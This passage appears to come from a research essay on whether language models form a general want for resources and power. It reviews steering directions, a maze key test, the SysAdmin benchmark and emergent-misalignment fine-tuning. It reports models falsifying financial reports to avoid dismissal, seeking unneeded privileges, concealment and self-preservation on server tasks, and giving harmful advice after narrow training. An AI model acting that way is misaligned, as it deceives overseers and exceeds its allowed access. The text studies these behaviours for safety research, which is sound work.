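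None of the seven traits is about money or self-preservation. One of the prompts for power-seeking told the model to maximize its influence and control, and an opposing prompt told it to defer to human oversight. The resulting direction may have as much to do with disobedience as with resources.

Another way to compare traits is cross-steering, which means steering with the direction for one trait and measuring the others. Yap (2026) did this in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, using a Qwen model that could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. He built directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and ran 1,800 trials. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls asked the user for help and none ran code. With the autonomy direction, 5% asked for help and 48% ran code.

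All five directions made the model ask for help less often, and Yap concludes that they mainly act on a single "agency axis," from deferring to acting independently. Yet the directions were nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines no higher than 0.086. Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the directions came from different layers, but the two from the same layer, for tool use and risk-taking, were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.065.

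Different directions can have the same effect on a model's behavior. Suppose a model has just two internal numbers, and its tendency to act alone is their sum. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises that tendency by 1, although the cosine between the two directions is 0. Cross-steering can therefore show that two directions lead to the same behavior even when their cosine shows that the directions themselves are different.

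The starting places matter more for learned value. Under the learning rule in the first section, a reward in one situation changes the prediction for another only to the extent that the two share features. If money corresponded to (1, 0) and permissions to (0, 1), rewards for money would not raise the predicted value of permissions, even if steering toward either made the model act alone. A model could therefore have a single axis of behavior and still learn to want money without learning to want permissions.

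The evidence for a single axis is also weaker than it looks. Yap scored a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help, so a run in which it did nothing got full marks. In the reported risk-taking condition, 70% of the runs contained no tool calls. Steering with the deference direction also made the model defer less, the opposite of the intended effect. Perhaps any strong steering disrupts the model's habit of asking for help. Steering equally strongly in random directions would test this, but the 35 steered conditions do not appear to include any random directions.

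Yap's best result is that a readout can be accurate even when its direction doesn't produce the matching behavior. Readouts for tool use and risk-taking were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use direction made the model take more actions. The risk-taking direction only suppressed the model's requests for help. Similarly, a readout that detects how rich or powerful someone in a story is might have no connection to what the model tries to get.

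Low cosines don't prove that two concepts are separate either. Braun studied steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with separate sets for wealth-seeking and power-seeking. For the same behavior, different kinds of training prompt gave clearly different directions that steered about equally well. For many behaviors, the effect of steering varied from one question to the next, and steering worked better where the individual examples agreed on a direction. Nghiem and colleagues found that paraphrasing their prompts changed the power-seeking direction in Qwen, and the new direction had a cosine of 0.65 with the original. If a wealth-seeking direction in that model had a cosine of 0.6 with the original power-seeking direction, it would be almost as similar to it as the direction from the paraphrased prompts.

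Two directions can also have a high cosine similarity without reflecting a shared concept of resources. Braun's prompts for wealth-seeking and power-seeking both mention achieving goals, and that alone could make the directions similar.

Self-preservation also has its own direction. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) told four models that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal, then had them write a company's annual financial reports. All the reports were accurate in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three models falsified 80% of their reports and the fourth falsified 40%, though each model had only five trials. Lu and colleagues report that, in a wider set of scenarios, such misbehavior correlates with a self-preservation direction and that steering along this direction changes the misbehavior.

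No one seems to have compared the directions for wealth-seeking, power-seeking and self-preservation in the same model. Researchers would have to extract all three from the same layer, using prompts that share as little wording as possible, and compare the cosines between them with the cosines between paraphrased versions of each. They could then steer the model toward wealth and check whether it also seeks permissions it doesn't need.

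### Useless keys and extra privileges

If a language model has picked up a general want from text, it might collect useless resources in a game nobody trained it to play. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B small text mazes, with K for the key and D for the door. When a locked door blocked the way, the model got the key and reached the goal in every run.

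With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. In a third maze, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

The 17% is the clearer result. Some wasted moves would go toward the key by chance, and the 67.3% needs comparing with how often the model takes the same route when the key isn't there. Arghal and colleagues tested the model in a maze without the key, but they don't give that figure in their main results. They conjecture that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

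If so, GPT-OSS-20B would have acquired its attraction to keys in other training, unlike the agents that hoarded keys after earning rewards with them. But keys are so familiar as useful objects in games that the attraction could be specific to them. To find out whether the model is drawn to resources in general, researchers could replace the key with a battery or a coin and compare it with an equally conspicuous decoy, as in the test with a held-out resource described earlier. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, so the model may sometimes have picked up the key in case it mattered.

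Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the maze's contents from inside the model. In one size of maze, a linear readout recovered the contents of only 39.1% of the cells, while a small network recovered 75.7%. A concept of resources might be similarly hard to find with linear methods, so failing to find a single direction for it would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested something closer to the server example from the first section. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row. A judge model looked for five kinds of power-seeking beyond what each task required. It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. The reviewers also checked a sample of the unflagged tasks and found nothing the judge had missed. The corrected rates for individual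 models ranged from 0 to 5.56%.

If a model had one general desire for power, it should tend to score high on all five kinds or low on all five. Azarm and colleagues report the average score for each kind before correction, shown here as percentages.

| Model | Self-preservation | More autonomy | Resource acquisition | Changing the environment | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
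| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to seek power | 7.8 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 8.0 |

Excluding the last row, a different model has the highest score in each column. Across the seven models, the correlations between pairs of columns range from −0.22 to 0.49 and average only 0.07. These results look more like several separate habits than a single want.

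It is weak evidence, though, because there are only seven models and most scores reflect a handful of incidents. The scores are also imprecise. GPT-5 mini has 3.7% for resource acquisition but an overall corrected rate of only 0.28%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high partly because it could see the names of later tasks, guessed what they involved, and started on them without being asked.

The last row comes from a check that the judge could detect power-seeking. For this check, Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions to acquire more privileges, expand its role and persist when told to stop. It scored between 6.1% and 8.3% on all five kinds of behavior, including self-preservation and concealment, where it had scored 0 before. The model can evidently produce all five on request, although the instructions named several of them. This is consistent with the model having a broad concept of power but little tendency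 to pursue it unprompted.

The circumstances in which models sought power also give little sign of a standing want. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks offer more opportunities, and models may also reach for extra access when they get stuck. A threat to shut down models that failed too many tasks didn't increase power-seeking overall, with a rate of 1% under the threat alone and 2% without it. When Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the required pass rate, it openly went back to repair earlier tasks. These results fit a system that treats power as a means to finish its work, much as Gwern would expect.

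These results may not carry over to current models, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are no longer the most capable systems. Ten short tasks also leave little time for accumulated resources to become useful.

### Does training on one resource spread to others?

A model that has a general concept of resources but doesn't want them could still learn to want them in later training. This might take little training, because pretraining may already have made the shared feature strong. In the earlier calculation of how value spreads, a shared feature one-fifth the size of a local one needed a hundred training settings to give a prediction of 0.80 in a new setting. A shared feature twice the size of a local one needs only one training setting to give the same prediction.

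A direct test would be to reward a language model for accumulating money in trading tasks, then count how often it requests permissions or computing time it doesn't need. Training a second model on the same tasks without that reward would show how much of the change in these requests came from rewarding money in particular.

The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on programming answers that contained security flaws. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

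According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented insecure code as educational. The educational code still had security flaws but served a different purpose. The effect's spread therefore seems to have depended on the code's role and not only on how it looked, and a general want for resources would have to depend on role in the same way.

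The size of the effect varies a lot with the training data. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on separate sets of 1,000 examples and asked each resulting model 72 open-ended questions. After training on subtly risky professional advice, 29.2% of the model's usable answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after training on insecure code.

Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner of the first section), Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that it is easier for a model to learn to be broadly harmful than to learn to give bad advice on one subject while staying the same elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the training schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a version of the model that had learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

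Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. The more the activity for the training prompts overlapped with the activity for the test prompts, the more similarly the training shifted both. This is roughly what the learning rule in the first section predicts. If it holds for resources, the effect of rewarding a model for money would spread to permissions to the extent that the model already represents the two alike, and the inherited concept would be a good guide to what else the model would learn to want.

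But harmfulness may be unusually easy to generalize. Developers train models to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones on every subject, so the shared feature is probably strong before the narrow training starts. They have no comparable reason to teach a model to distinguish acquiring resources from not acquiring them, since many ordinary tasks require acquiring resources. The experiments also mostly trained models to imitate written answers. Reward training gives a model more chances to learn where a resource stops being useful, and it may strengthen reward-seeking instead, as van der Weij and colleagues predict.

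Broad misalignment may also be more than one thing. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of harmful behavior in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave very differently. They also cite earlier work in which insecure code tended to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while incorrect advice tended to produce harmful recommendations. The effects of training on money might likewise spread to computing credits but not to political influence, though none of the eight kinds of behavior they measured was resource-seeking.

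Nghiem and colleagues measured power-seeking inside their models during fine-tuning. The main internal change was a shift away from harmlessness and helpfulness and toward power-seeking, but the shift toward power-seeking was small in most runs. The power-seeking direction also tends to point partly away from harmlessness, so a model that becomes less harmless can score higher on power-seeking without wanting anything new. In Llama and Gemma, even training on ordinary mathematics problems shifted the models in much the same direction, though not as far.

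Some of the effect may depend on incidental features of the data, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length explained most of why a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. With lengths matched, researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A test that trained models on money would also need to control for length, because a model that had only learned to write longer plans might request more of everything.

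Researchers also disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Domingues and colleagues describe one account, in which the training strengthens a misaligned character that the model already represents. This suggests another way a general want for resources could develop. Greedy people in fiction often want money, influence and secrets together, so rewarding a model for greed in one setting might bring out a character who wants all three. The want would then cover the things that greedy characters want in human stories, and might never extend to resources such as an open diagonal for a bishop in chess.
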